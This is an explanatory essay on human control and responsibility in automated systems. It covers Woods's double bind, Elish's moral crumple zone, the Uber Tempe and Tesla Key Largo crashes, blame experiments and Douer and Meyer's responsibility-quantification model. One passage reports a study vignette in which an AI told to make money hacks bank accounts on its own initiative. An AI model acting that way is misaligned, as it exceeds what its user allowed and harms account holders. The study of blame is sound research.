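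Their example outside driving is a program that scores job applicants on their words, facial expressions and tone of voice in recorded video interviews. The employer sets a passing score and receives a list of those who passed, with no explanation of the scores. Suppose a manager has a duty to choose fairly, and the authority to set the passing score and decide whom to hire. She can't tell whether the program rejected a good candidate for smiling too little, so her duty goes beyond her ability.

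The employer could repair this by letting her see the reasons for the scores and watch some of the rejected interviews. It could also narrow her duty to choosing fairly among the people on the list, and make someone else responsible for testing the scoring, with the access and time to do it. Asking her to sign a statement that she has reviewed the recommendations wouldn't help.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the property necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system can have it to a greater or lesser degree, and they expect designers to judge case by case how much is enough.

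The 2024 model by Flemisch and colleagues is shaped like the bow-tie diagrams that the chemical industry uses to analyse accidents. The critical situation is the knot in the middle. Everything that leads up to it, including design, training and law, is on the left, and the consequences are on the right. The model also places the human and machine inside larger systems, from organisations and societies to the whole planet.

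The 2024 model adds autonomy as a condition for control, because others can influence a situation so strongly that a person no longer controls it. The bank employee who has to approve 60 loans an hour would pass the 2012 test, since she can recognise a bad loan and is allowed to refuse it, but she lacks the autonomy the 2024 model requires.

Flemisch and colleagues think that people can be made accountable for meaningful control only if they have enough ability, authority and autonomy to exercise it. This is a good condition for blame or punishment, but it is too strict for accountability that only requires an explanation, such as when a driver has to explain a crash to the police.

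### Should the rules also run in reverse?

In the 2012 model, people who think highly of their own ability often want authority to match. Ability and authority together can also create a duty, as when someone could have helped a person in danger and didn't. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, participants considered human judges and advisers more responsible for their tasks than AI programs with the same roles, and attributed more authority and skill to the humans.

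Suppose designers treated these tendencies as rules. If authority must not be smaller than ability, and must not exceed it either, the two sets are equal. If everything a person can do and may do is also her duty, the third set is equal to them as well:

responsible for = permitted = able

The results would be absurd. A driver who can drive at 200 km/h would have permission, and then a duty, to do so. Two equally skilled pilots would both have a duty to fly the aircraft at the same time. An organisation could never keep a capable person or machine in reserve.

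Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues first state that ability should not be smaller than authority, but a page or so later they write that authority should not be smaller than ability. Together, the two statements imply that authority and ability should be equal. The reversed sentence is probably a slip, since the rest of their discussion depends on the original rule.

The objection doesn't require exceptions to the rules, though the tendencies do have exceptions. A strong swimmer who sees a child drowning probably has a duty to help, because she is able to, the need is urgent and the risk to her is small. Her ability alone doesn't oblige her to patrol the beach every weekend.

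### Losing an ability to escape a duty

A more serious objection is that the rules seem to reward neglect. If responsibility should not exceed ability, the driver with the phone appears to lose her duty to brake as soon as she can no longer do it. Likewise, a surgeon who never practises would have fewer and fewer duties as her skills declined.

A violation of the rules means that the sets are out of proportion, but it doesn't determine which set to change. When the driver looks at her phone, the right correction is for her to look up. She also had a duty to watch the road, and she was able to do it. She failed in that duty first, so the blame for a crash can be traced to that failure, as it is for the drunk driver.

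The rule should state explicitly that a person is responsible only for what she could have done *if she had carried out her earlier duties*. If the driver had been watching, she could have stopped within 100 metres but not within 60, so she is responsible for stopping for an obstacle 100 metres ahead but not for one 60 metres ahead.

The same qualification protects people who lose an ability through no fault of their own. Suppose an airline wants its pilots to fly by hand in emergencies but schedules almost no manual practice. A pilot can't keep up her skill without time in a simulator, and the airline decides who gets it. If she loses the skill, the airline has neglected its duty, and it can't excuse itself by saying that she had a duty to be ready.

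### Emergency stops and borrowed ability

Many factories let anyone press a machine's emergency stop, even a visitor who can't tell a dangerous noise from a normal one. Her authority seems to exceed her ability, but most people would think this sensible.

The relevant ability is to use the button well, which the visitor can't do. If the task were described more narrowly, as pressing the button, she would be able to do everything she has permission to do. But that would make the rule too easy to satisfy, since even a toddler can press the button that launches a missile.

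As an exception, it is reasonable to give people authority beyond their ability, but only for actions that reliably lead to a safe state. Suppose a needless stop costs €500 and an injury that a stop would have prevented costs €100,000. Letting visitors press the stop button is then worthwhile if more than about one press in 200 prevents an injury, so visitors can judge badly most of the time and still do more good than harm. This calculation depends on stopping being safe and cheap, and would be different for a button that shuts down an aircraft's engines.

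The override in HAVEit's emergency mode doesn't fit this exception very well, because it returns control to a driver who isn't ready instead of stopping the car.

The 2012 model's definition of ability creates another difficulty, because it includes a person's resources and even the abilities of those resources. This makes sense for a junior surgeon, who may operate because a senior colleague is standing beside her. But if the car is one of the driver's resources, she is "able" to drive safely with her eyes closed for as long as the car works. She would then satisfy the rules even if she could do nothing useful herself.

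An assessment of a person's ability to fulfil a duty should leave out any resource whose failure she has to deal with. The driver's duty is to step in when the car makes a mistake, so the car's skill can't count towards her ability to do that. The colleague's help can count towards the junior surgeon's ability if her duty is to operate, but not if her duty is to notice when the colleague is wrong.

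### Why the proportions drift

A system that satisfies the rules at first may soon break them, because ability, authority and responsibility change at different speeds. Ability changes fastest. A driver can lose some of it within a second by picking up a phone, and a camera can lose some in a patch of fog.

Other changes in ability are slow and easy to miss. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention that a program can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. In the hiring example, applicants might learn which expressions raise their scores. People adapt too, for example by driving faster when the car helps them steer.

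Permissions usually change when someone redesigns or approves a system. HAVEit's experimental cars could do nearly all the driving in some conditions by about 2010, but Flemisch and colleagues date the first approval of a Level 3 system, Mercedes's Drive Pilot, to 2 December 2021. Software permissions can change much faster. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book about AI agents that write and run code, recommends giving an agent permission for one approved operation and ending that permission when the operation finishes. It also recommends retesting what an agent can and can't do whenever its role or tools change, because a platform may alter them while the agent is in use.

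Duties tend to change last, because people set them in contracts, policies and laws. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of coding agents, separates who may start a piece of work, who performs it, who must check it, and which party is responsible for the output. It identifies the responsible party from each provider's policy documents and records it once per provider, so a customer who checks three changes a week may have accepted the same responsibility as one who checks three hundred.

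A reviewer's ability to check changes depends on how many she receives. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares the rate at which AI agents produce decisions that need approval with the rate at which a person can understand them. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a change to a program and has six hours a day for reviewing, so she can understand 18 changes a day. If the number the agents send her rises from 15 a day to 90, she has only four minutes for each. She can no longer understand them all, although her skill, her authority to approve them and her duty to check them haven't changed.

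Romanchuk and Bondar use "responsibility vacuum" for a decision that takes effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They argue that beyond a certain volume, review stops working instead of gradually getting worse. They offer no measurements for this, and a sudden failure seems unlikely if some changes take two minutes to understand and others take an hour.

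They also argue that adding automatic tests makes the problem worse, because the reviewer looks at the test results instead of the code. That can happen, but tests also catch errors. If the tests save her time and she spends it reading the riskiest changes, her ability to find the remaining errors may increase. They propose making someone responsible for whole batches of changes, or for the whole system. To satisfy the rules, that person would need a reliable way to estimate how many bad changes are getting through, and permission to slow the agents down.

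Designers can sometimes make permissions follow ability automatically, as HAVEit did when it removed a mode after a sensor failed. But nobody can rewrite a contract each time a driver's ability briefly drops, so whoever sets a duty should base it on what people can do on an ordinary bad day, when they are tired and behind schedule. Someone should also have the duty, and the time, to compare ability, authority and responsibility again whenever the software, staffing or workload changes.

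## Operators held responsible for what they could not control

If nobody repeats that comparison, an operator can remain fully responsible for a task after she has lost the means to carry it out. She may not find out until something goes wrong and people ask why she didn't stop it.

### Accept or reject

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods imagined a computer consultant of a kind that companies were starting to build. The program asks for data, a person collects them, and the program offers a solution. Its designers count it as a success if its solutions are usually correct. The person is responsible for the outcome and may in principle accept or reject any solution, but Woods asked whether she has that authority in practice.

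Woods saw a danger that the operator would stop judging the machine's solutions individually. She might reject them all, perhaps after finding some reason to call the machine unreliable, or accept them all because the consequences for her of a mistaken override would be too serious. Woods called this a double bind, because she has to answer for the result but the only decision left to her is one she can't make well.

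A calculation (not one that Woods made) shows why an operator drifts toward almost always accepting the machine's answer. Suppose a doctor uses a program that gives the wrong diagnosis in one case in 20. If she accepts a wrong diagnosis, her hospital is forgiving, because everyone relies on the program. If she overrides a correct one, she is in serious trouble. If the second mistake is nine times as bad for her as the first, overriding is in her interest only when she is more than 90% sure that the program is wrong.

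Now she notices an odd test result that is ten times as common when the program is wrong as when it is right, which raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 34%. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does a patient four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, she should override whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. But she accepts the diagnosis, because 34% is far below the 90% she needs to justify an override. To reach 90%, she would need a sign that is 171 times as common when the program is wrong as when it is right. If the program improves until it errs only once in 100 cases, the sign would have to be 891 times as common, so a better program makes it harder for her to justify an override.

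The opposite penalties push her to the other extreme. If the hospital punishes her for every error she lets through, and punishes a needless override only one ninety-ninth as severely, she should override whenever the chance of an error is above 1%. That chance is 5% even when nothing looks unusual, so she ends up diagnosing most patients herself and the program is no help.

Better information would let her tell good solutions from bad ones, but the consultant gives her little of it. Woods noted that such programs often produced scores that could only rank the possible answers, but displayed the scores as if the differences between them meant something. He also quoted a complaint that programs for laying out electronic circuits do the whole job except for five wires, which the engineer has to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so he has to think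 through the problem from the beginning.

She also needs expertise to recognise a bad solution, and that expertise fades without practice, as it does for Bainbridge's plant operators. As it fades, the signs she notices become less reliable, and she has even less reason to trust her own doubts. Even if she solves every problem herself and compares answers, she still has to decide which to believe when they differ.

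Woods was describing an imaginary system, and he presented the double bind as a risk. He cited earlier reports of it among users of decision aids and operators of automated plants, but gave no figures for how often it happened. He suggested designing the machine's output as evidence for a person who is still working on the problem, rather than as a solution to accept or reject. He pointed out that people who take a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility.

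### Three ways to be wrong

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) applied the idea to anyone who is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to do what she thinks necessary. A written procedure can put her in this position as easily as a machine can.

Their main example is Larry Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's managers ordered staff to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Mechanics given a bad procedure had to either break the rules or do the job badly. They could ask for permission to depart from it, but this was so slow that work fell behind. Licensed staff could also be fined personally for errors. Staff coped by secretly working around the rules, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not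 what he said".

Woods and colleagues then list the ways in which someone who works with an advisory program can turn out to have been wrong:

- She followed the program's advice, and the advice was bad.
- She rejected the advice, and it was good.
- She rightly rejected bad advice, but her own solution failed too.

The last item matters because detecting the machine's error isn't enough if she then has to solve, under pressure, a problem that the machine couldn't. Her critics also know the outcome, which Woods and colleagues argue biases their view of her decision. If a program is right 95% of the time and she had no sign of trouble, following it was reasonable even though it failed.

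Charles Billings, who developed an approach to human-centred automation, started from the premise that people who remain responsible for safety must keep *effective* authority. The word "effective" makes this stricter than the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. A hospital could satisfy that rule on paper by giving a doctor permission to override, but punish mistaken overrides so heavily that she never dares to use that permission. Woods and colleagues describe the research on splitting authority from responsibility as limited but consistent in showing that organisations that do it cope badly with surprises.

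### Elish's moral crumple zone

The double bind describes an operator's position while she works. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), examines what happens to her afterwards. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the designers and managers behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

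At Three Mile Island, a valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open and let water drain away. The operators had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. The official inquiry criticised the plant's management, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. As Elish points out, "human error" in such accounts usually means the operator's error. Humans had also designed the control room and left a clogging filter in service for weeks.

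Her account of Air France 447, the airliner that stalled over the Atlantic after its airspeed probes froze, shows most clearly how operators come to be blamed. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, and nobody certifies the autopilot and pilot together. The autopilot counts as working correctly if, when it can't continue, it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So if it disconnects as designed and the pilots then lose control, only the pilots can be counted as having failed. Airbus already knew that the probes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. A typical American news report mentioned this only in its second half.

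A moral crumple zone differs from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to pick a victim. Certification rules can direct blame at the operator even if everyone involved is honest and nobody wants to protect the manufacturer.

Elish also describes accidents in which this didn't happen. In the 1980s a computerised radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and a newspaper headline blamed the computer. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that patients reported pain. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a widely publicised accident. Another difference is that the operators in her other cases knew something was wrong, which makes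 it easier to believe that they could have put it right.

Elish chose her cases to explain the concept of a moral crumple zone, so they can't show how often it applies. The definition requires that people misattribute responsibility, so calling an operator a moral crumple zone depends on first finding out how much control she had. In road accidents, this is often the hardest question to answer.

### Tempe, March 2018

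On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental system, fitted to a Volvo, did all the driving along a mapped route. One operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

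The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Looking down |
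| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began. The alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

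When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg. Even if she had braked instantly, and as hard as police thought possible on that road, the car would have needed about 20 metres to stop. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had lost the ability to do so because she wasn't watching the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking at the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but the data show that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

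She had been trained and had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had given her a performance award a few months before.

Uber had made the test more dependent on the operator than it needed to be by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its automatic braking alone would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. But after the crash, Uber found a way to make the Volvo functions available during testing.

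Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). A camera recorded the operator's face throughout the trip, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely used such recordings to check on its operators. A supervisor watching this one would soon have noticed a problem, because she looked down at the console 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

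The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, overseen its operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against overreliance on automation. Herzberg had crossed while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was weak. The board does not assign blame, and the law bars its reports from civil claims for damages.

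The criminal law treated the operator and the company differently. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate the operator further, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses.

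In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The offence matches what she controlled quite well, because it concerns the risk she created by not watching and doesn't require proof that she could have saved Herzberg. In that respect, her conviction is not a good example of a moral crumple zone. The overall result is a better example, since Uber's managers chose the software, the staffing and the lack of supervision, and no criminal court examined those choices. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state.

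### Miami, August 2025

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, jurors had to compare the operator's responsibility with the manufacturer's. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that he was supposed to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction where it should have stopped and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

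Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which prevented the car from braking by itself, and that no car at the time could have avoided the crash. McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much.

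On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set the compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. The judge, Beth Bloom, later refused to set the verdict aside.

The jury judged Tesla more harshly than the 33% alone suggests. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, were almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation. The percentages are a judgement about fault and have to add up to 100%, so they don't measure how much control each party had over the car.

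| | Ability | Authority | Control | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator | Could probably have avoided or softened the crash if watching | Take over at any time | Whether she watched; almost none over the car in the last second | Criminal conviction, probation, restitution |
| Uber | Could change the software, staffing and supervision | Run the tests, under very few state rules | The conditions of the test | Settlement; suspension of testing; no criminal charge |
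| McGee | Could drive, but not while searching for his phone | Steer or brake at any time | Where he looked, and the accelerator | Settlement; 67% of the fault |
| Tesla | Could change the warnings, the driver monitoring and where Autopilot worked | Design and sell the system within the rules | The conditions for using Autopilot | 33% of the fault; punitive damages |

The two companies fared differently partly because one case was criminal and the other civil. A criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and if prosecutors charge only the operator, nobody has to determine the company's share of the blame. A civil jury in Florida needs only to find that fault is more likely than not, and can divide it between the operator and the company. The cases show that blame can extend beyond the operator, though two cases can't show that civil courts generally treat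 operators more fairly.

### Experiments on blame

In an experiment published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues tested whether people tend to blame the human. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control of it. One drove and the other could intervene, and each could be a person or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. If a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Tempe was such a case, because the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and the operator failed to look.

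In 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues studied whether people blame drivers less when automation makes drivers less able to avoid a crash. Participants judged crashes of partly automated cars in which the driver could not reasonably have taken over in time. They recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash but still put most of the blame on her, ahead of the car and its manufacturer. This is close to what Elish's concept predicts. It also suggests that teaching the public about the limits of supervision might not be enough to change whom they blame, because these participants already knew the driver's ability was reduced.

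Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people will blame a machine heavily in other circumstances. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The AI hacks into bank accounts, which the user never suggested. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. This difference is 0.66 standard deviations of the gap between each person's two ratings. They also rated the AI as more of a cause than the user, with averages of 80 and 42.

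A second study, with about 160 participants, varied who made the decisions. When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, participants shifted blame to the user, rating the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, it received 73 and the user 49, almost the same as when it chose only the method. Participants seemed to care who had decided on the hacking, but not whether the AI had also chosen the goal.

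Another 160 people read versions in which the human and the AI swapped roles, so that the AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. They rated that person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had done the same thing in the second study. People therefore judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same act, even though they readily blame machines.

Carro and Lagnado also tested stories that included the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had skipped its security tests and the user had left the AI running unsupervised. Participants rated the company as a major cause. They rated the user as less of a cause than participants had in the study that didn't mention a company, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The two studies had different participants, and the story changed in two ways at once. But leaving the AI unsupervised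 should, if anything, have raised the user's rating, so mentioning the company probably lowered it. This supports Elish's claim that news coverage helps determine who gets the blame.

The results don't establish a general rule that people blame the human. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which participants blamed humans less than the systems. A user who makes an innocent request also differs from an operator whose job is to watch. The participants all read short, invented stories in which the facts were certain, whereas the Miami jury heard weeks of conflicting evidence. The experiments show a tendency that judges and investigators ought to guard against, but they can't determine who deserves blame.

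### Neglecting a duty that one could have done

Operators sometimes deserve blame, and the idea of a moral crumple zone can become an excuse for them. Uber's operator accepted a paid job that was mainly watching the road. She had the training to do it and could have left her phone in her bag. She is responsible because she chose to stream a show, just as a driver who picks up her phone on the motorway is responsible.

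Suppose a different operator had put her phone away and watched the road, but her mind had wandered after two uneventful hours and she had reacted a second too late. It is easy to refrain from watching television at the wheel, but hardly anyone can stay fully alert for hours while nothing happens. If most conscientious people would have failed in the same way, the duty to stay alert was unreasonable, and blaming her would shield whoever set that duty from blame.

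The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of overreliance on automation. That it was typical doesn't excuse her, but it means her employer, Uber, should have expected it. Both can be fully to blame. Blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, as shares of damages do, so a strong case against Uber does not weaken the case against its operator. People find this hard to keep in mind. Carro and Lagnado's participants could have given every party a high score, yet they lowered the user's score when the company appeared.

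There is also some evidence that accountability makes supervisors more careful. In an experiment Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people monitored a simulated task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid. It matters that they knew this beforehand. Uber's operator could also have expected to answer for a crash, but on an ordinary evening nobody was likely to ask her about the phone.

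After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that chimes and sends a report to the driver's supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The chime gives the driver a chance to correct herself before anyone is hurt, though it wouldn't have helped the test-track drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road.

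The standard an operator is judged by matters as much as whether she is held accountable at all. If the hospital judges its doctor by how each case turns out, it leaves her in the double bind. If it instead asked whether she acted sensibly on what she knew, she would have to explain why she ignored a sign that made an error 34% likely, but she would have nothing to fear from a reasonable override that turned out to be mistaken. Once the penalties for her two mistakes are proportional to the harm each does to the patient, she has a reason to override when an error is 20% likely.

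## Measuring how much the human contributes to the outcome

A doctor who overrides her program only when she has good reason to will still follow it most of the time, and her hospital may wonder how much she adds. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a way to calculate the human's share in determining what she and the machine do together. Douer and Meyer call this share her responsibility, in the sense of causal responsibility, which is separate from duty and blame.

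### Entropy and the formula

The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone would be about a result before learning it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. If a result Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is:

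H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The *conditional* entropy H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. The human's share is:

share = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action the human and the machine end up taking. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements of the situation, Yₐ is its analysis (a probability for each possible situation), and Yₛ is the action it selects. The share is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about the final action that would remain for someone who knew the machine's measurements, analysis and selected action.

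The formula measures the human's contribution only indirectly, as the part of the action that the machine does not explain. This makes sense only if nothing else affects the action, and Douer and Meyer explicitly assume that there is no noise inside the system. If a loose cable reversed one command in ten, the formula would count the cable's effect as the human's contribution.

They also assume that the human, the machine and their surroundings behave in a stable way, so that a long record gives reliable probabilities. An operator who is still learning or getting tired violates this assumption, though researchers can recalculate her share at different times to see whether it settles. Finally, the model leaves out time, so it can't represent a driver who makes the right choice half a second too late.

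### Reversing one recommendation in ten

When the machine only makes a recommendation, Y, and the human decides, the formula shortens to H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z).

Suppose the machine recommends A or B equally often, and the human reverses one recommendation in ten at random. The final choice is still A half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the final choice nine times in ten, which leaves as much uncertainty as the biased coin:

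H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The human's share is 0.47 ÷ 1, or about 47%. The table compares her with people who treat the same machine differently.

| What the human does | H(Z) | H(Z given Y) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 1 bit | 0 | 0% |
| Reverses 1 recommendation in 100 at random | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| Reverses 1 in 10 at random | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 47% |
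| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 1 bit | 0 | 0% |

The person in the last row changes every decision, but her share is zero because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do. The share measures how unpredictable she makes the outcome, which can differ greatly from the proportion of decisions she changes. If she ignored the machine and always chose A, the outcome would have no uncertainty to divide, and the share would be undefined.

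The other 53% is the part of the outcome that an observer could predict from either the human or the machine, so it does not belong to the machine alone. Reversing the formula to measure how much of the outcome the human's choice leaves unexplained gives zero, because she always makes the final choice.

### Better machines and different preferences

The main example in the 2018 paper is a weapon that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not. An operator then decides whether to fire. She can see something the machine doesn't measure, such as the object's appearance, and she knows how reliable the machine is. A perfectly rational operator would therefore require less evidence of her own before firing at an object the machine had classified as a target.

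The operator's share of the outcome depends mainly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this as *detection sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target. At zero, the observer can only guess. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her share is below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If she is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, her share is close to 100%. When they are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little useful information even when her own detection is poor.

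The operator makes the final decision in all these cases. Improving the machine can reduce her contribution to the outcome almost to zero without changing her authority.

These figures assume that the operator and the designers have the same preferences. If the designers mainly want to avoid missing a target, while she mainly wants to avoid killing civilians, the machine will classify many objects as targets that she wouldn't fire at, so she has to rely more on what she sees. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share is below 10% when she and the machine require similarly strong evidence, but 40–50% when one requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other.

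The model gives the operator the same share whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it, as long as she makes the same choices. Douer and Meyer infer that the difference between these arrangements is sometimes smaller than people think. But the difference is very large if she is distracted, because only the second weapon fires if she does nothing.

### Inspectors in a laboratory

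*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items were taller on average, but many intact ones were just as tall. A machine showed red if it classified the item as defective and green if it didn't. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

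Half the students did an easy version of the task, and half did a hard version in which the heights overlapped more. Everyone worked with a weak machine and a strong one for 100 items each, and the first 50 were practice. Alone, the weak machine gets about 69% of items right and the strong one about 87%. The students' sensitivity matched the weak machine's in the hard task and the strong machine's in the easy one.

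In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two strong machines. One machine weighted errors the same way as the students' point system. The other put much more weight on avoiding missed defects, so it showed red for about 80% of the items, although only half of those were defective.

The table compares the share the model predicts for a perfectly rational student with the average share calculated from what students actually did. The last column gives the students' rating of their own contribution, from 1 to 7, based on three questions, such as whether they could have done as well without the machine.

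| Task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, with different preferences | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The less obvious prediction, about preferences, held up well. Students relied much less on an excellent machine when it weighed errors differently from them.

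Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98. This means they rise and fall together, but their values can still differ greatly. In the two rows where the model predicted 12%, the measured shares were more than three times as high. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. In the first experiment, students with the hard task and the strong machine did worse than the machine would have done alone.

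Students' ratings of their own contribution also correlated with their measured share (0.94). But the students seem to have based their ratings more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed.

The 2018 formula is the right one for checking the predictions. The version printed in the 2019 paper swaps the human's and the machine's choices in the numerator, which would give 48% in the last row instead of the 73% the paper correctly reports.

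### Judging someone else's share

The students also rated how far another person using the same machine "remains responsible" for the work. These ratings followed the same pattern as those of their own contribution, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The two questions were worded differently, which weakens the comparison. Students with the hard task and the strong machine rated their own contribution at 2.5 but the other person's responsibility at 4.3, perhaps because "responsible" made them think of duty.

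A later experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Thirty pairs of students did the hard task with both a weak and a strong machine. One student in each pair made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. The human's measured share was 81% with the weak machine and 49% with the strong one, close to the earlier results.

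On average, the two roles gave similar ratings. But the students who made the decisions lowered their rating from 4.5 to 2.5 when the machine was strong, while the observers lowered theirs only from 4.2 to 3.1. Observers noticed that the strong machine was better but didn't fully account for how much the other student relied on it.

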